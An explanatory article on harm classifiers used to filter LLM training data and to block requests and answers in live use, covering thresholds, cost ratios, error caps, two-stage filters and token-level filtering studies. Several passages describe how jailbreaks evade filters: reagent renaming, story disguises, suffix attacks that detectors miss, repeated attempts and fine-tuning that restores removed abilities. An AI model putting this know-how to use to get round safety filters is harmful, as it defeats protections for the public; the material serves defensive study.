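# The costs of harm-filter errors in training data and in live use

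## Harm filters and the two places they are used

A harm filter is software that scores text for how likely it is to be harmful and acts on text that scores too high. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use harm filters at two points. Before training, a filter can remove harmful documents from the training data. After release, a filter can block harmful requests from users and harmful answers from the model. In both places, filters mistakenly flag some harmless text and miss some harmful text.

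One classifier design from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has done both jobs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built it to guard a model in use. They start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sets out which kinds of content to restrict and which to permit. For example, the rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry but restrict explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers for both kinds of content. The researchers add versions that are paraphrased, translated or rewritten with known tricks for evading safeguards, and they train two classifiers on the result. One scores the user's request. The other scores the answer as the model produces it, and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a set level.

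In August of the same year, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, applied the design to training data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their classifier scored every document in a training collection for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a set level and trained new models from scratch on the rest.

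OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reuses its tools in a similar way. Its free Moderation API lets outside developers check the text and images passing through their applications. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also uses the API, together with other safety classifiers, to help keep harmful material out of its training data. Makers of open tools also group live filtering with training-data filtering. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists the available software for both in a single column headed "Online filtering (and Offline data cleaning)".

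### From text to score to action

Harm filters rely on a harm classifier, a program that takes in a piece of text and returns a number. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a typical one, the model behind the Moderation API. For each input, it returns a score in each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and advice on committing crimes, along with a yes-or-no flag for each category and one for the input as a whole. Each category has a written definition. The definition of "sexual", for example, covers material meant to arouse but excludes sex education. A high score therefore means that the text resembles what somebody has defined as harmful, but the classifier cannot check whether the text would ever hurt anyone.

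To turn a score into an action, the operator picks a threshold, the score at or above which the filter acts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a classifier called Jev, describes a simple rule that blocks a request if it scores 0.50 or more and otherwise sends it to the model. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful text but also more harmless text. Thresholds of different classifiers are hard to compare because the classifiers may distribute their scores differently. For example, Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.939 in their data filter, but that filter is not necessarily more lenient than Jev with its threshold of 0.50.

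Many filters use more than one classifier, mainly to save money. A two-stage filter runs a fast check on everything and passes only the suspicious text to a slower, more accurate one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses such a filter on training data. Any document containing two or more terms from a keyword list goes to a trained classifier, which decides whether to drop it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to a model in live use. The first stage can be oversensitive, since a false alarm there adds only a little computing and the second stage can still clear the text. The Jev study also tested a variant with two thresholds. It blocks requests scoring 0.90 or more and lets those under 0.30 straight through. For anything in between, the model writes an answer and Jev scores the answer as well.

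### The two errors

A false positive is harmless text that the filter flags, and a false negative is harmful text that it lets through. The table gives invented counts for a filter that has processed 100,000 pieces of text.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 (false positives) | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

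The base rate is the share of all text reaching the filter that is harmful, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful text that the filter flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged text that is harmful, here 900 of 2,880, or about 31%, so more than two-thirds of the text this filter flags is harmless.

Recall describes how the classifier treats harmful text, while precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose the same filter, which flags 90% of harmful text and 2% of harmless text, is applied to 100,000 pieces of text, of which only 10 are harmful. It flags 9 of those and about 2,000 harmless ones, so its precision falls below 0.5% even though the classifier has not changed. Precision measured on a test set in which half the examples are harmful is therefore a poor guide to how the filter will do on ordinary web pages or conversations, where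 harmful text may be far rarer.

### Where each filter sits

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across a large collection of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining. A curation filter is a harm classifier that removes documents or words from the training data before this stage begins. OpenAI's summary describes such safety filtering and lists keyword rules and model-based classifiers among the measures the company may use to exclude illegal material.

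Pretraining often ends with a shorter phase on selected data, called annealing or midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialist material. A developer can filter the two collections differently. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every document that the keyword list flagged in either phase. In another, they applied that rule only to the general text, and in the final phase they kept flagged documents that the trained classifier cleared.

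Post-training comes next and turns a predictor of text into an assistant. The model trains on examples of good answers and receives rewards for responses that its developers prefer, which teaches it to follow instructions and decline some requests. Developers treat this as separate from data filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, describes both. The developers used automated filters to remove sexual material and personal data from the pretraining text. Later, they trained a second copy of the pretrained model specifically on safety and combined what it had learned with the abilities of their main model.

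The last stage is deployment, when people begin to use the model. A deployed system may include a live filter, a harm classifier that blocks requests to the model or answers from it. The model may decline a request because of its post-training, or the filter may block the exchange regardless of what the model would have done. Both count as over-refusal when the request is harmless, and the user may not be able to tell which happened.

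A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. It may have to overcome both the model's own resistance and separate classifiers. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure only the model's resistance, not the added protection from the classifiers that run in production.

### One decision per document, one per exchange

A curation filter processes a fixed body of text once, before anyone has used the model, so no user has to wait while it runs. O'Brien and colleagues' filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. The operator can also take time to inspect a sample of the flagged text and adjust the threshold before training starts.

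Chen and colleagues point out that some information, such as general scientific know-how, is dual-use because it can help a malicious user with a harmful task and a legitimate user with a useful one. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals might help a vaccine developer or someone planning an attack. The curation filter has to make one decision about the paper for every future user of the model, based only on the paper's text.

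A training-data filter can remove part of a document and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens, so the model can still learn from the rest of an article that contains one dangerous paragraph. They either leave the flagged words visible as context but don't train the model to predict them, or replace them with a blank placeholder.

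A live filter has to make a new decision for every exchange, and quickly. Chat services show an answer word by word as the model produces it, so a filter that waited for the whole answer would keep users waiting. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues therefore estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful.

A live filter, however, can use context. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who told a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its reply, so the reply looked harmless on its own. The researchers responded with a classifier that scores the reply together with the conversation that led up to it. A company can also take account of the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal threshold can change for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and a separate safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations.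 A curation filter cannot make these distinctions because it runs before there are any users.

Live filters also face users who deliberately try to get past them, whereas most of the people who wrote the web pages in a training collection had no such aim. Cunningham and colleagues observe that adversaries typically develop new attacks once a defence has worked, so the text that reaches a live filter changes in response to the filter. An error rate that the operator measured last month on ordinary traffic may not hold for current attacks, whereas a test on a random sample of a fixed document collection stays valid for that collection.

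### What the filter is for, and who holds the model

Developers want to keep certain knowledge and certain propensities out of a model's answers. The knowledge includes things like the steps for making a nerve agent. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as producing insults or going along with harmful requests. A model can be rude without any particular knowledge, but it can't explain a laboratory procedure correctly unless it has learned the procedure or been given the text. To account for conflicting findings about filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data works better for knowledge than for propensities. They argue that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter may find. They expect no such benefit for propensities, because these don't depend on particular facts.

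A curation filter for knowledge has to separate target knowledge, which the developer means to keep out of the model, from retained knowledge, which is everything else the model should learn, including harmless subjects close to the target. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used a harmless stand-in, with medicine as the target and biology among the subjects to retain. Chen and colleagues targeted weapons information and checked for damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. The subjects closest to the target matter most because a classifier is most likely to mistake them for the target, or the target for them.

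Which of the two filters can protect a model depends on how the company releases it. Some models are available only through the company's own service, so requests and answers pass through its computers, where it can run any filters it likes. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, change and run the parameters, which are the numbers set by training. A business that builds a product on such a model may well add its own live filter, and several are freely available, but someone who wants harmful answers will run the model without one.

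Someone who downloads a released model can also retrain it to restore an ability that its developer tried to remove, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford's main reason for intervening in the data is that safeguards added after pretraining leave the ability inside the model, where a jailbreak or some fine-tuning may bring it out again. A curation filter changes what the model learns during pretraining, so its effects are present in every downloaded copy, including the effects of missing harmful documents and discarding harmless ones.

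## How error costs set a threshold

The threshold has to depend on how bad each kind of error is, so whoever sets it must decide how many false positives they would accept to avoid one false negative. Minimising the total number of errors, which *Imbalanced classification* (2020) lists as the classical approach, works badly when harm is rare. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a live filter that never flags anything misses every harmful exchange but is wrong only 0.001% of the time, and hardly any working filter could beat that error rate.

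### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that a piece of text is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the text may be harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN, because it may be harmful. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

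p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The standard reference for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If the two errors cost the same, the filter should flag text that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 1%, and the filter should flag even text that is 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a developer has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, but doesn't have to put a monetary value on either error.

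The short formula assumes that correct decisions have zero cost. In the general version, each error cost is the cost of misclassifying a text minus the cost of classifying it correctly. Elkan warns that people often measure these costs from inconsistent baselines. He criticises a well-known credit dataset that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal.

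The warning applies to curation filters, since dropping a document leaves the model in the same state whether or not the document was harmful. The sensible baseline is the model trained without the document. C_FP is then what a harmless document would have added to the model, and C_FN is the damage a harmful document would have done, minus anything useful it would have taught.

Costs can also differ from one text to the next. When a bank approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the amount of that payment, so the right threshold depends on the amount. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives each record its own threshold in such cases. A harm filter can similarly set a threshold for each category of harm. If missing a nerve-agent recipe costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm and missing an insult costs 5 times as much, the thresholds are about 0.01% for nerve-agent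 recipes and 17% for insults.

Sometimes the best choice is not to use the classifier at all. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applied the rule to a classifier for malicious edits, assuming that wrongly flagging an honest edit is worse than missing a bad one. The study tried false-positive costs from 1 to 50 times the cost of a miss. When a false positive cost more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best threshold on its data was 1, the top of the scale, where the classifier no longer separated good edits from bad.

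### Correcting a score for the base rate

The rule uses a probability, but a classifier returns a score. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 are harmful. Calibration holds only for text with the same base rate of harm as the calibration data. Developers often calibrate on data that is half harmful, because a random sample of ordinary text would contain very few harmful examples. An ordinary text that scores 0.9 is then much less than 90% likely to be harmful.

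Elkan proved how to convert a probability from one base rate to another. The conversion is easiest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, who study medical prediction tools, write it as a multiplication. For a score calibrated on balanced data, it is

odds of harm = (score ÷ (1 − score)) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)).

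This example uses a score of 0.9, which gives odds of 9 to 1, and two invented base rates. If 1 document in 1,000 in a training collection is harmful, the base-rate odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying the two odds gives 9 to 999, or 1 to 111, a probability of about 0.9%. Flagging the document is therefore worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 111 times as much as a false alarm. If 1 exchange in 100,000 in a live service is harmful, the same score gives 9 to 99,999, or 1 to 11,111, a probability of about 0.009%, so a miss must cost more than about 11,111 times as much as a false alarm to justify flagging the exchange.

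The same calculation run backwards turns a cost ratio into a threshold on the score.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold where 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Threshold where 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A hundredfold drop in the base rate has the same effect on the threshold as a hundredfold drop in the cost of a miss. If the cost ratios were equal, the live filter in this example would need a much higher threshold than the training-data filter. But the ratios may differ, because a missed exchange may give a complete answer to someone looking for it, while a missed document is one small part of what a model learns from.

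In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For live use, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so the weights don't mean that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one miss. If 1 request in 100,000 were an attack, they would imply that one miss is about 10,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

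Elkan's conversion is exact only if nothing but the base rate changes. The harmful texts must still look like those in the calibration data, and so must the harmless ones. Moving a classifier from web pages to conversations breaks this condition. Adjusting the odds doesn't fix that, so the operator has to recalibrate on conversations.

The scores also have to be accurate at the cut-off. Flores and colleagues point out that a classifier calibrated only there can support the best decision, even when its other scores are wrong. When harm is rare, the cut-off is often very close to the top of the scale, where a small difference in score means a large difference in odds. The odds at a score of 0.999 are about ten times the odds at 0.99.

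Some classifiers cannot make such fine distinctions. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two general-purpose language models to rate the probability that an email was malicious or unwanted. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different scores, and the top two were 0.95 and 1.0. An operator who calculated a threshold of 0.99 would have had no scores between those two to work with. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task produced 1,176 different scores.

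### From error rates to counts

Suppose a filter has 99% recall and flags 8% of harmless text. The table shows what it would do in the two settings above, with 100 million training documents and 10 million live exchanges.

| | Training collection | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text flagged | 99,000 | 99 |
| Harmful text missed | 1,000 | 1 |
| Harmless text flagged | 7,992,000 | 799,992 |
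| Harmless texts flagged per harmful text flagged | 81 | 8,081 |

The filter removes about 8 million harmless documents from the training data and blocks about 800,000 harmless exchanges. Filtering the documents is better than using no filter if a miss is more than 81 times as bad as a false alarm. For the exchanges, a miss has to be more than 8,081 times as bad.

Those averages don't show whether the threshold is in the right place, because flagged texts near the threshold are less likely to be harmful than the rest. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises recall on the documents from 99% to 99.5% and the false-positive rate from 8% to 12%. The filter then catches 500 more harmful documents and discards about 4 million more harmless ones, or roughly 8,000 for each extra catch. Across all flagged documents, the ratio is only about 120 harmless documents per harmful one. A developer who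 considers one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should therefore use the filter but not lower the threshold.

### Documents that repeat one another

The rule adds up costs one text at a time. This works for live exchanges if each blocked user loses about the same and each successful attack does separate damage. It works less well for training documents, because many of them teach the same things.

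Suppose 1,000 documents describe the same dangerous procedure, and a model learns the procedure only once it has trained on 50 of them. A filter with 50% recall misses 500 documents and one with 90% recall misses 100, so the model learns the procedure either way. A filter with 96% recall misses 40, so the model doesn't learn it, and raising recall to 99% makes no further difference. No single value of C_FN fits this case, because the cost of missing one document depends on how many others the filter has missed.

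Real learning is unlikely to have such a clean cut-off, but sharp changes do occur. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what a model learns can shift abruptly as the proportions of different kinds of data in its training mix change, and that the point at which this happens depends on the model's size. A leak that is harmless in a small model might therefore matter in a larger one, which is a reason to measure, in trained models, how the damage grows with the amount of leaked text.

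Two filters with the same false-positive rate can also do very different amounts of damage to retained knowledge, depending on which pages they remove. Losing a random 8% of the pages that explain how vaccines work would do little damage, because the remaining pages would cover the same material. But a classifier's mistakes depend on its training. If it flags words such as "virus" and "transmission", it may remove most of the pages on one narrow subject and few on others.

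The developer can still weigh expected costs, but has to do so for whole filters. It can compare models trained after different filters and judge whether the difference in target knowledge is worth the difference in retained knowledge. This is much more expensive than estimating error costs for single documents, because each comparison requires training at least one more model.

### Attackers who choose what to send

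Attackers look for weak points in live filters, so an average miss rate can understate the risk. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak inside a language model. They used twelve families of published jailbreaks and set the thresholds to flag about 5% of harmless requests. On the model Llama-3, a detector called MTK caught an average of 74% of attacks across the families. It caught 96% of one family, AutoDAN, but only 0.2% of another, SAA, which adds a special suffix to the request.

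The performance of the main probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also varied. It missed 2.4% of cyberattack requests disguised with known jailbreaks, but 42% when another model had hidden the requests inside stories.

Changing a filter to detect one family of malicious requests better may weaken its detection of others. MTK classifies a request partly by comparing it with stored examples of harmless and malicious requests. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious examples with ones resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and of the other families from 47% to about 10%.

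Repeated attempts raise the chance that an attack gets past a filter. If a filter misses 1% of attacks at random and an attacker tries 100 variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker can then reuse or share the successful version, so later misses are no longer random.

A cautious operator would therefore calculate costs using the miss rate for the known attack family that the detector misses most often. Even that rate may be too low, because the attackers in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests used published prompts without adapting them to the detector, which a determined person could do.

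Attackers also change the base rate. If word spreads that a jailbreak works, the share of harmful exchanges may rise within days, which lowers the right threshold.

### Capping false positives instead

Many developers would struggle to supply the cost ratio, because it is hard to say how many blocked chemistry students are as bad as one successful request for help with a nerve agent. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) notes that some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to cost precisely. Clinicians often set an acceptable level for one type of error and then minimize the other.

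Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, after a similar method in hypothesis testing. For a harm filter, the problem is to

maximise recall, subject to a false-positive rate of at most α,

where α is the cap. If the classifier is already built, the solution is the lowest threshold that respects the cap. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for their live filter in this way. A developer that cares more about misses can reverse the problem by fixing a minimum recall and then flagging as little harmless text as possible.

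A cap on the false-positive rate is easier to apply than a cost ratio because the rate depends only on harmless text. The operator needs a good sample of harmless text but doesn't need to know the base rate. But even a low rate can create a lot of work. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are malicious. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 500 legitimate emails go to human reviewers each day, and at 1.5%, about 750 do.

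The cap also implies a judgement about costs. If it puts the threshold at a balanced score of 0.9, then with the base rates used earlier, the operator accepts about 111 false alarms per extra catch in training data, or about 11,111 in live use. Setting a cap and weighing costs are similar enough that *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves the capped problem by assigning costs to errors. Before adopting a cap, a developer can work out the cost ratio it implies and consider whether that ratio is defensible.

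A classifier can also meet an error cap on a sample and exceed it in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample error rate at or below 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, because this method puts the sample rate at or just under the limit, and the true rate is about as likely to be above the sample rate as below it. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) found a similar result on safety datasets, where policies chosen by their results on sample data exceeded the intended risk budget in 51.7% of settings.

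Tong and colleagues fix this by leaving a margin. The operator scores n harmless texts that were not used in training and sets the threshold at one of the highest scores. When the threshold is the highest score, the true false-positive rate exceeds the cap α only if all n texts came from the lowest-scoring 1 − α of harmless text, which has probability (1 − α)^n. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 59 texts for a 5% cap and 2,995 for a 0.1% cap. Larger samples let the operator use a somewhat lower threshold with the same confidence, which improves recall.

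The margin protects against bad luck in sampling but not against an unrepresentative sample. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless requests from real users, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real requests brought the rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4% but lowered recall. On Llama-2, average detection across the attack families fell from 97% to 57%, and to 12.5% when the share of harmless requests flagged was capped at 1%.

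A strict cap on false positives can also lose too much recall when scores are coarse. Bista and colleagues used a method with a similar guarantee to hold false positives below 1%. Compared with a threshold that had exceeded the cap, the method lowered Claude Sonnet 4's recall from 94% to 88% and GPT-4o's from 89% to 56%. GPT-4o's recall fell so far because the next available score was much stricter than necessary, and the researchers judged its result unfit for use.

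### Why the first of two stages can flag so much

A false alarm in the first stage of a two-stage filter usually leads to a second check rather than a lost answer, so the first stage can use a much lower threshold. Suppose that wrongly blocking an exchange costs 1 unit, missing an attack costs 10,000 and running the second check costs 0.001. Under the cost rule, a single filter should block any exchange with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Suppose a second stage then catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Passing it a harmless exchange costs 0.011 on average, which is 0.001 for the check plus 0.01 for the risk of a wrongful block. Passing it a harmful exchange saves about 9,500 on average (0.95 × 10,000). The first stage should therefore pass on anything with more than about a 1 in 860,000 chance of being harmful,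 a threshold about 86 times lower than the single filter's.

In the earlier live example, the filter with 99% recall and an 8% false-positive rate blocked about 800,000 harmless exchanges. As a first stage, it would send those exchanges to a second stage, which would block 8,000 of them. Together, the two stages would catch 94 of the 100 attacks instead of 99. The operator would avoid blocking 792,000 harmless exchanges but miss 5 more attacks, a ratio of about 158,000 exchanges per additional miss. Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs of the two kinds of error.

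Cunningham and colleagues report figures from a real system of this kind. In their first version, they set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, and about 10% of all traffic went on to the second stage. In the later production version, a probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passed on would therefore have ended in a refusal.

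Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds, as in the Jev variant, and sent a request to a language model only when its probe score fell between them. Using the language model for 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

The second stage receives only what the first stage flags, so the recall of the pair can't exceed that of the first stage. This is the main reason to set the first threshold low. The second stage should also be measured on text that the first has flagged, because this text is harder to judge than ordinary traffic and two similar classifiers may make the same mistakes on it. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which makes the probe a more useful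 addition to a classifier than a second classifier would be.

The same reasoning applies to training data. If the first stage flags 8 million of 100 million documents, the developer can use about twelve times as much computing on each flagged document as it could if it ran the second check on the whole collection with the same total computing.

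## Harmful documents left in training data

When a curation filter misses a harmful document, the model trains on it. Rathi and Radford measured the damage in the most detail, by training series of models on data filtered in different ways and with different numbers of errors.

### How missed text becomes ability

A model can learn a subject from short passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford give an example from earlier work on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its developers trained it on English documents, a few of which quoted a sentence or so of French, and found that it could produce basic French. A filter that sorted whole documents by language would have correctly kept those documents, because they were in English.

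Dangerous knowledge could get past a filter in the same way. A long history of a terrorist group might contain one paragraph on how the group made its weapon. A classifier that gives the whole document a single score may rate it harmless because nearly all of the text is harmless.

Other documents help a model without containing any of the target facts. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to find text about medicine, but they wanted to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, which is not always the same text. Researchers who estimate how much each piece of training text contributes to a model's answers have found that some text improves an ability without stating the relevant knowledge. A statistics textbook, for example, might help a model interpret a clinical trial. A classifier for medical text would let the textbook through, and a test of the classifier would count that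 as correct. Measured recall can therefore overstate how much of the useful text a filter catches.

### Removing words or whole documents

Rathi and Radford trained models from scratch at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using a public collection of educational web pages. At each size, they compared a model trained on everything with models trained on filtered data. One filter dropped whole medical documents. The other two used the token methods described earlier, one hiding medical tokens and the other leaving them visible as context.

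To train a token classifier, the researchers needed examples with every medical token labelled. They labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two features related to medicine, and they extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" could therefore count as medical, rather than just the word "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on the labelled sample and ran it over the whole collection.

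The smaller models were too weak to answer medical questions, so the researchers measured how well each model predicted medical papers. They expressed the result as a compute slowdown. A filtered model has a 100-fold slowdown if it predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, hiding medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing medical documents.

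These slowdowns correspond roughly to differences in model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model was worse at medical text than an unfiltered model with 61 million parameters.

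The largest models could answer questions, but the filtered ones scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On the kind of health questions people type into search engines, the token-filtered models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering did less damage to these answers. Scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. The model trained with medical tokens hidden was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. It was harder to retrain in medicine than a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had suppressed after pretraining.

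Token filtering did better even though the document classifier scored higher on its own test. The document classifier's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. The scores count different things, because a page correctly labelled non-medical may still contain several medical sentences. The document test doesn't count these as errors, but the model still learns medicine from them.

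Removing more text could also explain the token filter's better result, so the researchers varied both thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained models with 521 million parameters on the remaining text. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter reduced biology ability less.

Medicine is an imperfect stand-in for weapons because it is such a broad subject. The slowdown describes average performance across many medical papers, but a person planning an attack may need only one procedure. A model could do very badly on average and still have learned one article that the filter missed, especially if copies of it appeared on many websites.

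### What a few more errors cost

Rathi and Radford also made their filter worse on purpose by flipping a random share of their best token classifier's labels between medical and non-medical. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise.

Before any labels were flipped, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping 10% of its labels raises the error rate to about 19% rather than 21%, because a few of the flips correct existing mistakes.

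The compute slowdown fell steeply with the first added errors and then levelled off, following a power law. As a hypothetical example, suppose the slowdown is 1,000-fold at an error rate of 11% and falls with the fourth power of the error rate. Raising the error rate to 12% reduces the slowdown to about 706-fold, a drop of nearly 300. At 40%, the slowdown is below 6-fold, and another percentage point reduces it by only about 0.5.

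This counts against partial filtering. A developer that goes from no filter to a mediocre one pays for the classifier and loses some harmless text, but gets little protection. Most of the benefit comes from improving a filter that is already good. A developer might therefore reasonably filter one dangerous subject very thoroughly rather than five moderately well.

Under the threshold rule, a developer choosing between 98% and 99% recall should give more weight to each missed harmful document than one choosing between 50% and 51%.

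In the earlier example, a model learned a procedure only after seeing 50 documents, so the filter could miss a few without causing harm. The noise experiment shows no sign of a similar safe region, since the slowdown was changing fastest at the lowest error rate tested. But that rate was 11%, so a safe region could still exist at 1% or 0.1%.

The experiment added both kinds of error at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of misses. Still, hiding some extra harmless text would hardly improve a model's medical ability, so the missed medical tokens probably caused most of the lost protection.

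The added errors were also random, which is a bigger difference from practice. They let through scattered tokens from every branch of medicine, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss whole passages of a particular kind, such as those in an unfamiliar language or slang. A complete set of instructions is more useful to an attacker than the same number of tokens scattered across a thousand pages. A real filter could therefore protect less well against a specific danger than a filter that makes random errors at the same rate.

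### Lower thresholds and larger models

A developer that can't make the classifier more accurate can lower the threshold instead. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters with progressively lower thresholds. Given enough scale, the more aggressive filters brought models closer to the goal of poor medical ability and good ability elsewhere. But they also made the models worse at everything, including the subjects the researchers wanted to keep.

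Invented numbers show why low precision can be tolerable. Suppose a collection contains 1 million medical tokens and 99 million others.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens removed | 90% | 99% |
| Other tokens removed | 2% | 30% |
| Medical tokens left | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Other tokens left | 97.0 million | 69.3 million |
| Precision | 31% | 3% |

Lowering the threshold cuts the remaining medical text by a factor of ten and the remaining harmless text by less than a third. At the lower threshold, only 3% of the text the filter removes is medical, but the model still has most of the harmless text to learn from. Rathi and Radford argue that a sufficiently large model learns efficiently enough to make up for the lost harmless text.

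They present this as a way to turn bad classifiers into good filters, but the evidence is indirect. They tested it by lowering the threshold of their best classifier, so the low precision was deliberate. A bad classifier might give some dangerous passages very low scores, and the developer would have to discard nearly all the data to catch them.

If large models can learn harmless subjects from less text, they may also be able to learn the filtered subject from less text. In the experiments, the benefits of filtering grew with model size. Rathi and Radford worry that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might pick up a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models now have around 3 trillion, more than 1,600 times as many as the largest model in the study.

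Labelling also gets harder as models get larger. To help with labelling, Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 and other models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, and a subtle passage that the labelling model misses might still be useful to the new model.

Large models may also be able to learn from a few examples that a user or a search tool gives them, in which case even a perfect curation filter would leave a gap. Rathi and Radford point out that a model working this way would have to reason about the dangerous subject at length. This would give a live filter more text to catch, but it wouldn't help if no live filter were in place.

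### Training methods that tolerate mistakes

Part of the problem is getting good labels for the classifier, and token filters have an advantage here. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of the document or sentence it came from, so that even "the" counted as medical in a medical article. A token classifier trained on these crude labels was only slightly worse at finding medical tokens. Filters built this way still worked, though they fell further behind as the models grew.

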